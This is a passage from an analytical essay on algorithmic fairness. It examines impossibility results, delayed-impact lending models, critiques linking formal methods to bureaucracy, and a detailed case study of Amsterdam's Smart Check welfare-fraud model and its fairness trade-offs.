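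The comparison fits fairness criteria well in one respect, because "fairness" can also be defined by several incompatible formulas, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing between them. Green and Viljoen therefore propose an "algorithmic realism", in which computer scientists would state their political aims, study how people actually use a tool, and consider whether a problem needs an algorithm at all. They concede that this would do little about algorithms that serve discriminatory policies or exploitative businesses.

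The history gives less support to the claim that formal reasoning strengthens bureaucracy. *Lochner* struck down a limit on working hours, which a state needs inspectors and records to enforce. In that case, formalism preserved an unequal arrangement by keeping administration out of it. Green and Viljoen argue that formal methods protect existing conditions, which may or may not include a growing bureaucracy.

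### Changing the frame in pretrial detention

Green's later article, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), connects the argument to an old distinction in legal and political philosophy between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also depends on the social hierarchies that shaped people before the decision and the harm the decision does afterwards. A college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores can satisfy formal equality but still be open to objection on substantive grounds if black students attended worse-funded schools.

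Green applies the distinction to pretrial detention by imagining a risk assessment that is never wrong. If judges had used it on the Broward County defendants in ProPublica's sample and jailed everyone it predicted would reoffend, they would have jailed 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants. Both error rates would be zero in each group and every flag would be correct, so the system would pass every criterion in the COMPAS dispute. The gap would violate only demographic parity. Green attributes the difference in reoffending, beyond any bias in whom the police arrest, mainly to past and present discrimination. On that view, judges who followed even a perfect tool would punish black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

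A designer who looks only at the decision can choose a better predictor, a different cut-off or a different criterion. Green adds two kinds of reform. His relational response changes conditions before the hearing. Examples include providing schooling, welfare and affordable housing, each of which he cites evidence for as a way to reduce crime, and decriminalising conduct that legislators outlawed to control minorities. His structural response changes what happens to people with high scores. A court could stop detaining people for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, as several jurisdictions have done without a rise in reoffending, or could offer high-risk defendants support instead of detention. Green also cites research in which detention reduced defendants' offending in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect on crime.

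The relational response is meant to equalize base rates across groups so that the impossibility theorems no longer apply. The structural response makes the conflict between fairness criteria matter less, but neither response refutes the theorems. Green still considers the formal approach appropriate when a disparity does not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not make one worse.

A judge cannot build affordable housing, however, and she still has to decide whether to release the defendant in front of her. Until legislators act, some people will continue to be jailed needlessly because of unequal error rates, so a criterion that reduces them has some value. Green's reforms also might not shrink the state. Supporting high-risk defendants requires caseworkers, eligibility rules and files, so a county could jail fewer people but employ more officials.

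### How meeting a criterion can harm a group

The arguments so far show that a criterion can miss an injustice. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed how satisfying a criterion could also leave the people it was meant to protect worse off.

In their model, a bank decides whom to lend to by credit score. Let *r* be an applicant's chance of repaying. The simulations assume that repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points and that default lowers it by 150. The expected change from a loan is therefore

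75*r* − 150(1 − *r*) = 225*r* − 150

which is positive only when *r* is greater than two-thirds. Below that point, an average borrower would have been better off without the loan, at least as measured by credit score.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only when *r* exceeds four-fifths. Without a fairness constraint, it refuses some people whom a loan would have helped, but it doesn't lend to people whom a loan would harm on average.

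Demographic parity changes this because it requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank could do so by turning away profitable white customers or by making unprofitable loans to black customers. Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and set the population at 18 per cent black and 82 per cent white. Because the white group is more than four times as large, the bank loses less money by relying more on the unprofitable loans. Suppose it lends to 100 more black applicants, each with a 60 per cent chance of repaying. On average, 60 of them gain 75 credit-score points each and 40 lose 150 each, for a net loss of 1,500 points. Once losses of this kind outweigh the gains on safer loans, the group's average score falls.

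Demographic parity lowered the black group's average credit score in the simulation where a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that demographic parity did not lower the group's average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either simulation. But Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can do harm under other conditions, and can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximizing profit. They found no general rule for which criterion is better.

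The result depends on the model's assumptions, including the 75- and 150-point score changes, which are chosen rather than measured. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. If the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, extra lending is more likely to help. The model also uses credit scores to measure well-being, which is a lender's view of it, so a borrower who paid for surgery with the loan and then defaulted is counted only as having lost 150 points.

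This harm is also different from entrenchment. The bank gives up profit to satisfy demographic parity, and nothing in the model makes the bank more powerful or harder to challenge. The intuition that equal lending must help the poorer group had hidden the danger, and a formal model revealed it.

Later researchers have mostly responded with more modelling. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible within limits on later harm. This is a sensible use of formalist incorporation, but it needs a measure of how earlier decisions affected the people in the data, which many institutions never collect. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) warns that groups that have reached parity can become unequal again through chance and advantages that parents pass on. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) models a bank whose decisions also affect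 how many members of each group apply in future. It argues that researchers cannot defensibly test long-term harm on real borrowers, because they would have to use rules they expected to fail. This helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find a more hopeful possibility with a model adapted from Liu and colleagues. On existing data, a lender usually has to accept some loss to become fairer, but once loans have changed the borrowers, a policy that gives fairness more weight can also turn out better for the lender. If fairness means helping the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, this can happen when a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point ends up less costly to the lender after receiving a loan than after a refusal. If fairness means closing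 the gap between groups, the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group, and its gains must outweigh the loss from those refusals.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a policy can look better on the lender's figures while its applicants are doing worse. When the lender counts its losses as prediction errors, its results can improve because applicants have become less able to repay, since poorer applicants are easier to refuse correctly.

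### Fairness as a property of the whole system

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the experience a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people it decides about, and not of the algorithm alone. He cites research on Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than black defendants. The difference arose because judges in different regions responded to the scores differently, and those in mostly white rural counties became more lenient. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, so an auditor who examined only the scores would have missed the difference.

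Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Some products score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on games, such as one where they wait as long as they dare before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity, which would check whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

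A bias audit may not reveal this kind of failure. A program that picked applicants at random would, on average, select the same share of every group and have the same error rates in each, so it would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds without using any information about the applicants. Narayanan thinks such tools still do harm, because they demean people who have to perform for a machine. Employers use them mostly for lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. This burden on poorer applicants is itself a disparity, but an audit of a single product would miss it, because the disparity is between occupations and the audit covers only the people who applied through that product.

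Better statistics would solve part of the problem. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that common audits can raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, and proposes tests that account for sample size. Ferrara also describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the groups' totals match even though the model reaches them differently, and offers a way to detect this. These methods would improve a bias audit, but an auditor could apply all of them to the balloon game without learning whether it predicts anything about work.

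Ferrara's title uses "structural" to refer to networks, rankings and comparisons between people. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by vendors, uses the word much as Green does, for injustice built into institutions, and argues that no statistical adjustment is enough to address it. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, similarly objects that formal definitions reduce fairness to something an engineer can verify in a system. It also reports that scholars in the humanities want people to ask first whether some systems should exist. These objections are compatible with Ferrara's advice about measurement because they concern different questions.

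Narayanan credits campaigners for algorithmic fairness with some successes. Amazon scrapped a CV screener after finding gender bias in it, and a British police force changed a risk tool after complaints that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. He doubts that either would have happened without public scrutiny or the threat of legal action. Both cases count against the claim that fairness criteria simply strengthen the institutions that use them. But he also sees companies gaining good publicity from bias audits while avoiding harder questions. He suspects that auditing hiring software is "a bandage for a bandage", because the software may itself cover up employers' ignorance of how to choose staff.

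Narayanan stops short of saying that the audits make matters worse. Many scholars assert or imply that small improvements forestall deeper reform, but he concedes that this is "hard to test empirically". To test it, a researcher would have to know what an employer or a court would have done if no small improvement had been available. The best substitute would be to compare similar institutions that did and did not adopt one, following them long enough to see whether either group attempted deeper reform.

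## Why do critics say that formal methods extend bureaucracy?

Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements forestall deeper reform. Other critics, some of whom wrote long before anyone studied algorithmic fairness, propose a mechanism that is easier to look for. They argue that formally describing an activity usually changes it, because people start to work, and sometimes to live, in ways that the description can record. If they are right, formal methods could spread written categories, files and fixed procedure even when their designers did not intend this.

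### Office workers who label their messages

In the 1980s Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, worked with Fernando Flores and others on The Coordinator, a message program for offices. They based it on speech act theory, the view in philosophy of language that to speak is to act. Saying "I'll send it on Friday", for example, is making a promise. Users of The Coordinator had to choose from a short list of acts, such as a request or a promise, to classify each message. They then typed the content and entered how the message related in time to earlier and expected ones. The program tracked these commitments, warned of possible breakdowns and stored a record.

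In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that The Coordinator would discipline the people who used it. She drew on studies of recorded conversation, which find that speakers shape what they mean as they see how the other person responds. "Have you looked at the budget?" may turn into a request, a complaint or small talk, depending on the answer. The Coordinator made the sender specify the kind of message in advance and recorded the choice.

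Suchman also argued that categories help some people to control others. She took an example from a 1966 lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about young Americans and their cars. Adults had categorised them as "teenagers", and they responded by inventing "hotrodders", a category whose membership they could police themselves. With The Coordinator, outsiders supplied the categories, and workers had to redescribe their dealings with each other to match. Suchman also noted that the designers promoted the program as a remedy for a "panicked, confused atmosphere" but reported the most success in organisations where users already felt confident of their position and power. She concluded that the program reproduced an established order.

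Winograd (1994) replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business early in the twentieth century. His grandfather put customers' money in his pocket and paid for supplies from it. This worked until the firm grew and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of what had gone in and out. Winograd argued that standard bookkeeping lets strangers do business with each other, and that shared labels for requests and promises do the same for an organisation with thousands of staff. He also denied that a notation stops people from seeing anything else, since choreographers can write down a dance in symbols and still discuss it in other terms.

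He conceded, however, that the people who do the work have to help describe it, and that it is dangerous to believe any description captures everything that matters to them. In his experience, such systems had succeeded much more in handling engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people resent explicit structure if their work has been loosely organized, but value it if they already struggle with a jumble of paper forms. This suggests that formal categories add less new bureaucracy to courts and welfare offices, which already have plenty, than to places that had little.

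In her reply, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepted that categories can help people as well as constrain them. She said the politics lies in who defines the categories and who has to live under them. In her reading, the Coordinator's designers had presented a manager's idea of effective work as everybody's.

Neither Suchman nor Winograd established how the program affected offices. Suchman analysed the designers' books and acknowledged that she had not studied the program in use, while Winograd drew on his own experience. Field reports that Suchman cites found that users adopted some features and ignored others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the program imposed strict discipline. The dispute is more useful as a guide to what to check, namely who chose the categories and whether the people they describe can ignore them.

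Suchman criticized The Coordinator as a technology of "accountability", meaning that it kept a visible record of workers' unkept promises. FAccT researchers, by contrast, usually want outsiders to be able to inspect an institution's records. Her objection therefore applies to their work only where frontline staff or decision subjects end up supplying records that someone above them holds.

### Reorganising work so that a computer can record it

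The computer scientist Philip Agre described the same process more generally. *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. People who worry about surveillance imagine being watched by a secret police force, like Big Brother. Agre drew attention to "capture", in which an organisation rearranges an activity into units that a computer can track as they happen. *Changing Places* (2001) divides this process into five stages. The table applies them to a library, mostly using Agre's own examples.

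| Stage | What happens | In a library |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | An analyst reduces the activity to basic things and actions. | The things are books and patrons. The actions include lending a book, returning it and declaring it missing. |
| Articulation | The analyst writes a "grammar" of permitted sequences. | A return must follow a loan. |
| Imposition | The institution induces or obliges people to act in those sequences. | A gate and a guard stop any book that nobody has checked out. |
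| Instrumentation | Staff install ways to record each action. | A librarian scans a bar code at every loan. |
| Elaboration | The institution finds further uses for the records. | The library uses them to decide which books to discard. |

The description begins to change the activity at the third stage. A regular reader who might once have taken a book home with a nod to the librarian now sets off an alarm at the gate. Agre also notes that people have to fill in forms, swipe cards and use a controlled vocabulary. Some refuse, and others comply so superficially that the records mean little. He did not oppose capture itself, since the records can be used to improve quality or give people advice as well as for surveillance. He thought designers faced a trade-off, because more structure allows a system to do more but also places a greater burden on its users.

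A designer can try to avoid the trade-off by using rough proxies that need no cooperation. Agre discusses a public display with a camera, whose designers treated a passer-by's glance as a sign of interest in the topic on the screen. Wrong guesses did no harm. But people who realized that their head movements affected the display wanted clearer cues so they could control it, and their glances started to become commands. Agre expected this to happen wherever people cared what a system did.

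Risk scores rely on proxies of this kind. Smart Check used the number of addresses on file, and a welfare applicant who learned this might put off registering a move, even though nobody had ordered her to. In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, Marichal asks whether people will learn to classify themselves as models require, though this is so far more a question than a finding. Transparency advocates have good reasons to recommend publishing a model's features, but doing so would make such adjustment easier.

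### A simplified map with power over people

In *To Live in their Utopia* (2021), Ali Alkhatib, a researcher in social computing, turned these concerns into a four-step argument about machine learning and bureaucracy. The paper tries to explain why algorithmic systems treat some people absurdly.

The first reason is that a model simplifies the world, as a map does. Alkhatib takes this idea from Scott, who described foresters who saw only the timber in a forest. Designers train a model on data that leave out most of what explains a person's life, so the model finds patterns only among recorded facts. For example, no dataset adequately conveys slavery, so a model may connect a black family's lack of savings with its postcode without including the history that explains both.

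Second, someone with power over the people on the map uses it. Simplification alone does little damage. When Alkhatib looked at his own step counts and saw two weeks with no running, he remembered that he had recently moved and was in quarantine. An insurer with only the counts would not know this and could raise his premium.

Alkhatib also draws on the anthropologist David Graeber. In *The Utopia of Rules* (2015), Graeber called bureaucracies utopian because they set standards that people cannot meet and then blame them for failing. He also insisted that force backs the paperwork. A review in The Anarchist Library quotes his remark that the police truncheon is where the state's "simple administrative schemes" and its monopoly on violence meet. Scott's work explains how officials form a poor picture of the world, and Graeber's explains why the people it describes cannot dismiss it and leave.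 Graeber contrasts bureaucracy with games, whose rules players can abandon at will. Alkhatib applies the contrast to online platforms, where suspension is a nuisance to a celebrity with other outlets but a disaster for someone who earns a living there.

Third, people have to fit the designers' map. Alkhatib writes that when powerful designers use such maps to transform the world, whatever the maps omit becomes a target "of erasure". His example is a system designed without allowance for transgender people. It pressures them to shed an identity they cannot shed, while most other users never notice the problem.

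Fourth, people who do not fit the system's model of the world cannot correct it. They may have no standing to complain, let alone a way to repair the system or escape from it. When people cannot leave an institution, its model may match their lives less and less, because the institution can overlook its mistakes without losing anyone.

Every description simplifies, including useful ones, so the argument depends on power and correction, which vary from system to system. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares two American systems that officials built in broadly similar ways. One was switched off only after nine years of litigation, a state supreme court decision and a $20 million settlement, which is close to what Alkhatib describes. In the other, the state bore the cost of a mistake, since the worst result was that someone received help they did not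 need. Both systems relied on simplified descriptions of people's lives, but they differed in who bore the consequences when those descriptions were wrong. The study also finds that routine politics tends to push welfare systems towards control, so the more lenient arrangement may be hard to keep.

### Is machine learning still bureaucracy?

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) think machine learning extends bureaucracy only in part. Scott used "high modernism" for the confident schemes by which states reordered society from above. Farrell and Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organise social and economic life "high-tech modernism". An algorithm classifies people as a bureaucracy does, but it also adjusts itself continually, somewhat as prices do in a market. Its categories can be very narrow, as when Netflix places each viewer in one of more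 than 2,000 "microcommunities".

For these critics, the most important difference is how people can respond. Someone who knows how an official has classified her can contest the label, act to fit it or join with others who share it. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used sex, race and marital status, and they refused loans in poor, mainly black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining that anyone could see on a map. Credit scores then gave each person a separate number, which was harder to fight collectively. Newer models use signals as indirect as the average battery level of an applicant's phone, and people with low battery levels do not know who else is in their group, so they cannot easily organise.

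This account counts against the idea that algorithms simply extend bureaucracy. Weber described bureaucracies as having rules that people can learn and appeals to a higher official, and a score that nobody can interpret offers neither. Some of the harm that Farrell and Fourcade describe comes from losing these safeguards. A published table of error rates by sex or race would restore a little of what borrowers lost, because it would give them a shared category on which to base complaints.

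danah boyd, a technology researcher who spells her name in lower case and who co-wrote the paper on the five traps, sees less of a break. boyd (2023), in *The Structuring Work of Algorithms*, is a reply to Farrell and Fourcade, and calls high-tech modernism an extension of "the very same logics". Her example is software that allocates shifts. A designer could ask workers when they want to work and with whom, and optimise for that. Employers buy the software, however, so designers usually optimise for employers. Many workers get too few hours to qualify for benefits, and the shifts are often arranged so that they rarely get to know one another well enough to form a union. boyd blames the financial and political setting that makes this acceptable, and not the algorithm. Her example counts against any general claim that formalising work disempowers workers, since the same formal method could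 serve either side.

Dan McQuillan draws the closest link between formal methods and bureaucracy. In *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, he argues that bureaucracy and machine learning both depend on distance and abstraction. Officials strip away the detail of people's lives so that they can apply one policy to thousands of strangers. Machine learning starts from data already stripped of that detail. It treats each person as a point in a space and adjusts the model to shrink the total gap between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. McQuillan thinks these operations sort people into groups in a way that inclusive training data cannot fix. One of his examples is SyRI, a system that Dutch officials ran only in poor neighbourhoods, which searched government databases for people who resembled past benefit cheats. Unusually high water use, for instance, might suggest that someone who claimed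 to live alone did not.

The likeness is real, but part of it depends on using the word "distance" in two senses. Officials chose to use SyRI on the poor, which the geometry did not require. An office could use the same calculation to find people who have never claimed money they are owed.

Staff can also close some of the distance. In *Angry Citizens and Black Belt Employees*, Justesen and Plesner observed a public debt-collection agency whose algorithm sorted citizens by their calculated "readiness to pay". Employees added their own moral and emotional categories to the results. This supports Winograd's view that people reinterpret whatever scheme they are given, though a debtor might well prefer the algorithm's category to the employee's. A Jotwell review of research on tenant screening makes the related point that algorithms move discretion to an earlier stage instead of removing it.

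### From deployed systems to fairness methods

These complaints mostly concern systems in use. Several of the critics do not go on to claim that defining equalised odds, or auditing a model against it, also extends bureaucracy. Suchman and Agre were writing about other kinds of software. Farrell and Fourcade mention the technical debates about fairness, then set them aside to ask how algorithms govern. Burk (2021), in *Algorithmic Legal Metrics*, accepts questions of bias and fairness as legitimate and objects only that scholars have paid little attention to the known social harms of scoring people.

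Alkhatib divides AI development into creation, which means finding new places to use AI, and maintenance, which includes making existing systems more fair, accountable and transparent. In his view, even if a team debiased its data and reviewed its code perfectly, the system would still drift away from reality if the team ignored who had power over whom. This makes fairness methods insufficient. They would be harmful only if maintenance kept a system in use that people would otherwise have abandoned, and the four steps don't imply that this happens.

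boyd's reasons are more specific. A call to "de-bias" data assumes that neutral data could exist, and once a formula has authority, people who want a different result go to work on its inputs. Until 1929, members of the United States Congress fought after each census over how to share out seats. Congress then fixed the number of seats and the formula in advance, and the struggle moved to the census itself. This is a good example of a formal rule that relocated a political argument without ending it. It isn't clear that the country was worse off for arguing about the count.

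She also points out that tests for discrimination usually rely on categories that the state maintains. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 named race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the government then had to collect data in those categories to support claims. A machine learning system can disadvantage a group of people who match no legal category, and an auditor who checked only the legal categories would miss it.

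The sociologist Barbara Kiviat makes the most careful argument about the methods themselves in a *Sociological Theory* article that she discussed for SAGE Sociology (2023). She distinguishes two ways of describing a person. One is as a case, a row in a spreadsheet with the same columns as everyone else, which is the form that both offices and algorithms need. The other is as an actor in a narrative, with reasons and circumstances, where one event leads to another.

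Kiviat connects this with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative justice, which concerns how people fare relative to one another, and noncomparative justice, which concerns whether each person gets what she is due. When people are recorded as cases, comparative justice is easy to check and noncomparative justice is hard to check. For example, American regulators and consumer advocates have objected to credit scores that count medical debt, because a patient who arrives at hospital unconscious has not chosen to borrow. This objection is noncomparative, since it would hold even if she were the only borrower in the country. To make it, somebody has to explain how she came to owe the money, but the credit file contains only the debt.

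Kiviat thinks fairness researchers define fairness as equal treatment of similar people or equal rates between groups partly because they start with a spreadsheet. She says the format encourages such comparisons without forcing them, as a door handle invites people to pull. Her claim needs some qualification. Fazelpour and Lipton, whose complaint about decisions made on irrelevant grounds she cites, contribute to the fairness literature themselves. A formal criterion can also set a fixed limit instead of comparing groups. For example, an office could promise to flag no more than 2 per cent of clean applications in any group. But keeping that promise would still leave open whether a hospital bill should count against a patient.

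Kiviat does not think stories are better overall. They can bring bias back in, and only a table of cases would reveal that courts give black men longer sentences than others for the same crime. Her argument supports a modest version of the claim that formal criteria depend on a bureaucratic description, namely that how records are structured influences which injustices researchers define. It does not establish whether meeting a criterion gives the record-keeper more power.

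Officials have long defended bureaucracy as a way to limit their staff's partiality through strict rules. McQuillan argues that research on de-biasing "exactly complements" this outlook because it offers a technical cure for partiality and a formal audit as proof that it worked. An agency can then present the scoring of welfare claimants as an administrative upgrade that needs no democratic debate. He thinks the fashion for algorithmic ethics distracts from the way technical methods are replacing politics.

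This is a version of the strengthening claim, and it plausibly explains how passing a test could weaken opposition. McQuillan supports it mainly by showing that two outlooks are similar. His cases, which range from Swedish benefit payments to Australian rules for jobseekers, show officials using automated systems harshly, but they do not show an office using a good audit to silence its opponents, as the claim requires.

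### Did the bureaucracy come first?

A defender of fairness criteria can answer that critics are blaming the measurement for bureaucracy that existed before anyone measured it. Amsterdam investigated welfare applicants before it had a model. Broward County had its arrest records and COMPAS scores before ProPublica asked for them, and reporters could count false positives without any defendant or clerk having to behave differently. Winograd's experience also supports this answer, since his colleagues' tools worked well for hiring paperwork in large organisations, where law and company policy had required regular records for years.

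The critics' best answer comes from Agre's stages, because measuring fairness sometimes requires new capture. To work out its false positive rate, an office that normally checks only flagged applications would have to investigate a sample of the applicants it had passed. To compare ethnic groups, it would also have to record or guess everyone's ethnicity. Some applicants would then face a home visit despite having given no cause for suspicion, and all of them would have another entry on file. boyd's history of the Civil Rights Act describes this extra record-keeping on a national scale.

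However, a fairness rule that adds administration can make institutions easier to challenge. The data that the government collected under the Act helped people bring discrimination claims, often against organisations that would have preferred not to be counted.

Suchman's work suggests another answer, that a measurement is not neutral if it adopts the institution's idea of a mistake. This is a sound objection to ProPublica's use of arrest records, but it identifies an omission by the reporters rather than a change they caused. The criterion could have altered the county's work only if officials there had started acting on it.

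The critics' argument fits some uses of a criterion much better than others. Reporters who apply a criterion to old files do not change how the office works, at least until someone reacts to the story. An office that adopts a criterion as a design target has to choose which groups to compare, label past cases, and keep collecting outcomes to check whether it is meeting the target. Some of that work will be new, and staff who know that managers are watching the number have a reason to make decisions that improve it.

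## What happened when Amsterdam built a welfare check around a fairness criterion?

Amsterdam made a fairness criterion one of the design targets for Smart Check, and it applied the same measure to the caseworkers whose first reading of applications it hoped to automate. It also let outsiders test the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce parts of its own earlier analysis, but the results broadly matched its internal reports.

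### The aim and the criterion

Until 2007 the city's welfare department visited every applicant at home. It later investigated only selected applications, but more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, provided for the Pulitzer Center story. The city wanted Smart Check to send fewer people to investigators and choose them better. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay it. City officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

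Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see which facts raised an applicant's score. For instance, an employee could see that earlier benefits had raised a score, but not whether the office had judged the past cases correctly.

Those past cases also differed from the applications the model would screen. The office had already investigated everyone in the training data, and more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population.

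The city chose an equal false positive share across groups as its fairness target. This share is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do real harm and that groups should bear that harm equally. They also considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (one minus the PPV), but rejected it because they thought it had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

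### One model under four criteria

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
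| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Lighthouse Reports does not say which dataset these figures come from, but they probably come from the city's training and test data. Dividing the wrongly flagged share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that did not need investigating, which is 40 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 53 per cent for Dutch applicants. The other 60 and 47 per cent were "investigation-worthy", and rates that high fit the training data far better than ordinary applications. The source is still uncertain, because the city found a similar gap in wrongful flags when it later tried the model on more recent applications.

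A critic of the model could cite the first three rows as evidence of bias against non-Dutch applicants, and a defender could reply that flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right, as the last row shows. The figures also imply that the model missed 56 per cent of the Dutch applications that merited investigation and 41 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. If mistakes missed at the start turn into debts later, as the city feared, the higher miss rate was also worse for Dutch applicants.

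The choice of measure also affects how large the disparity looks. By the city's criterion, non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but by the false positive rate they were 70 per cent more likely. The wrongly flagged share equals the false positive rate multiplied by (1 − *p*), the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate, and that proportion was lower in the non-Dutch group. The city's figure therefore greatly understated the risk to innocent non-Dutch applicants. In a population where about 7 per cent of applications needed investigating, (1 − *p*) would be 0.93 and the two measures would be nearly equal.

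### Reweighting the past

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications residents had made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

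The city also checked its caseworkers and found roughly the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This would be surprising if models simply copied the prejudices of the people who produced their training data.

This may have happened because the training data contained only people the office had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the model would have learned to treat records typical of Dutch applicants as safe. The implied rates of 47 and 60 per cent fit this explanation, but they also fit a real difference between the groups.

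The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contained 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom merited investigation, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 would bring both totals to 50. Swapping the weights would balance the cases that did not merit investigation. Using a combination of addresses and income as a stand-in for nationality would then not improve the model's predictions in training.

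This adjustment aims to remove the difference between the groups' records. That is correct if the difference came from how the office chose and judged its cases, but it introduces an error if the groups really differed. The city could not tell from the labels alone which was true.

In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and the city found it 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct any other disparity. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, fared worse after the reweighting. The city had not made this comparison. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that balanced totals for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of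 migrant women in certain postcodes.

### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

As the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of result "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, and says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This overstates the theorems, which show only that certain criteria cannot all be met exactly at the same time. A system that meets none of them can often move closer to several at once.

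The original model's figures provide a counterexample. If the office had cancelled a random 35 per cent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 34.6 per cent of each group. A third of the remaining non-Dutch flags would still have been wrong, so the gap in false discovery rates would not have changed. But the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen from 44 to 29 per cent, reducing the gap with Dutch applicants from 18 percentage points to 3. Even the gap in missed cases would have narrowed, from 15 points to 6.

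This would be a poor policy because it would miss another 12 applications worth investigating for every 100 non-Dutch applicants, and staff would have to look up each person's nationality. But it would narrow one gap without widening the others.

The city's criterion is also easier to combine with other criteria than the false positive rate is. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so an office can equalise all three across groups even when base rates differ. If it flags 30 per cent of each group and a third of those flags are wrong, it wrongly flags 10 per cent of each group. The trade-offs that Lighthouse Reports observed in Amsterdam came from the particular model, data and adjustment used there.

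### The live pilot

City councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city has said it began in April. Staff ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

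The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The disparities had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

A case history on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's open research site, is more favourable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The model had replaced the caseworkers' first reading during the pilot, so the city had to compare it with earlier figures. The accounts may differ because they used different earlier figures. Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight on performance because it published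 the counts behind its analysis. The accounts are closer on bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

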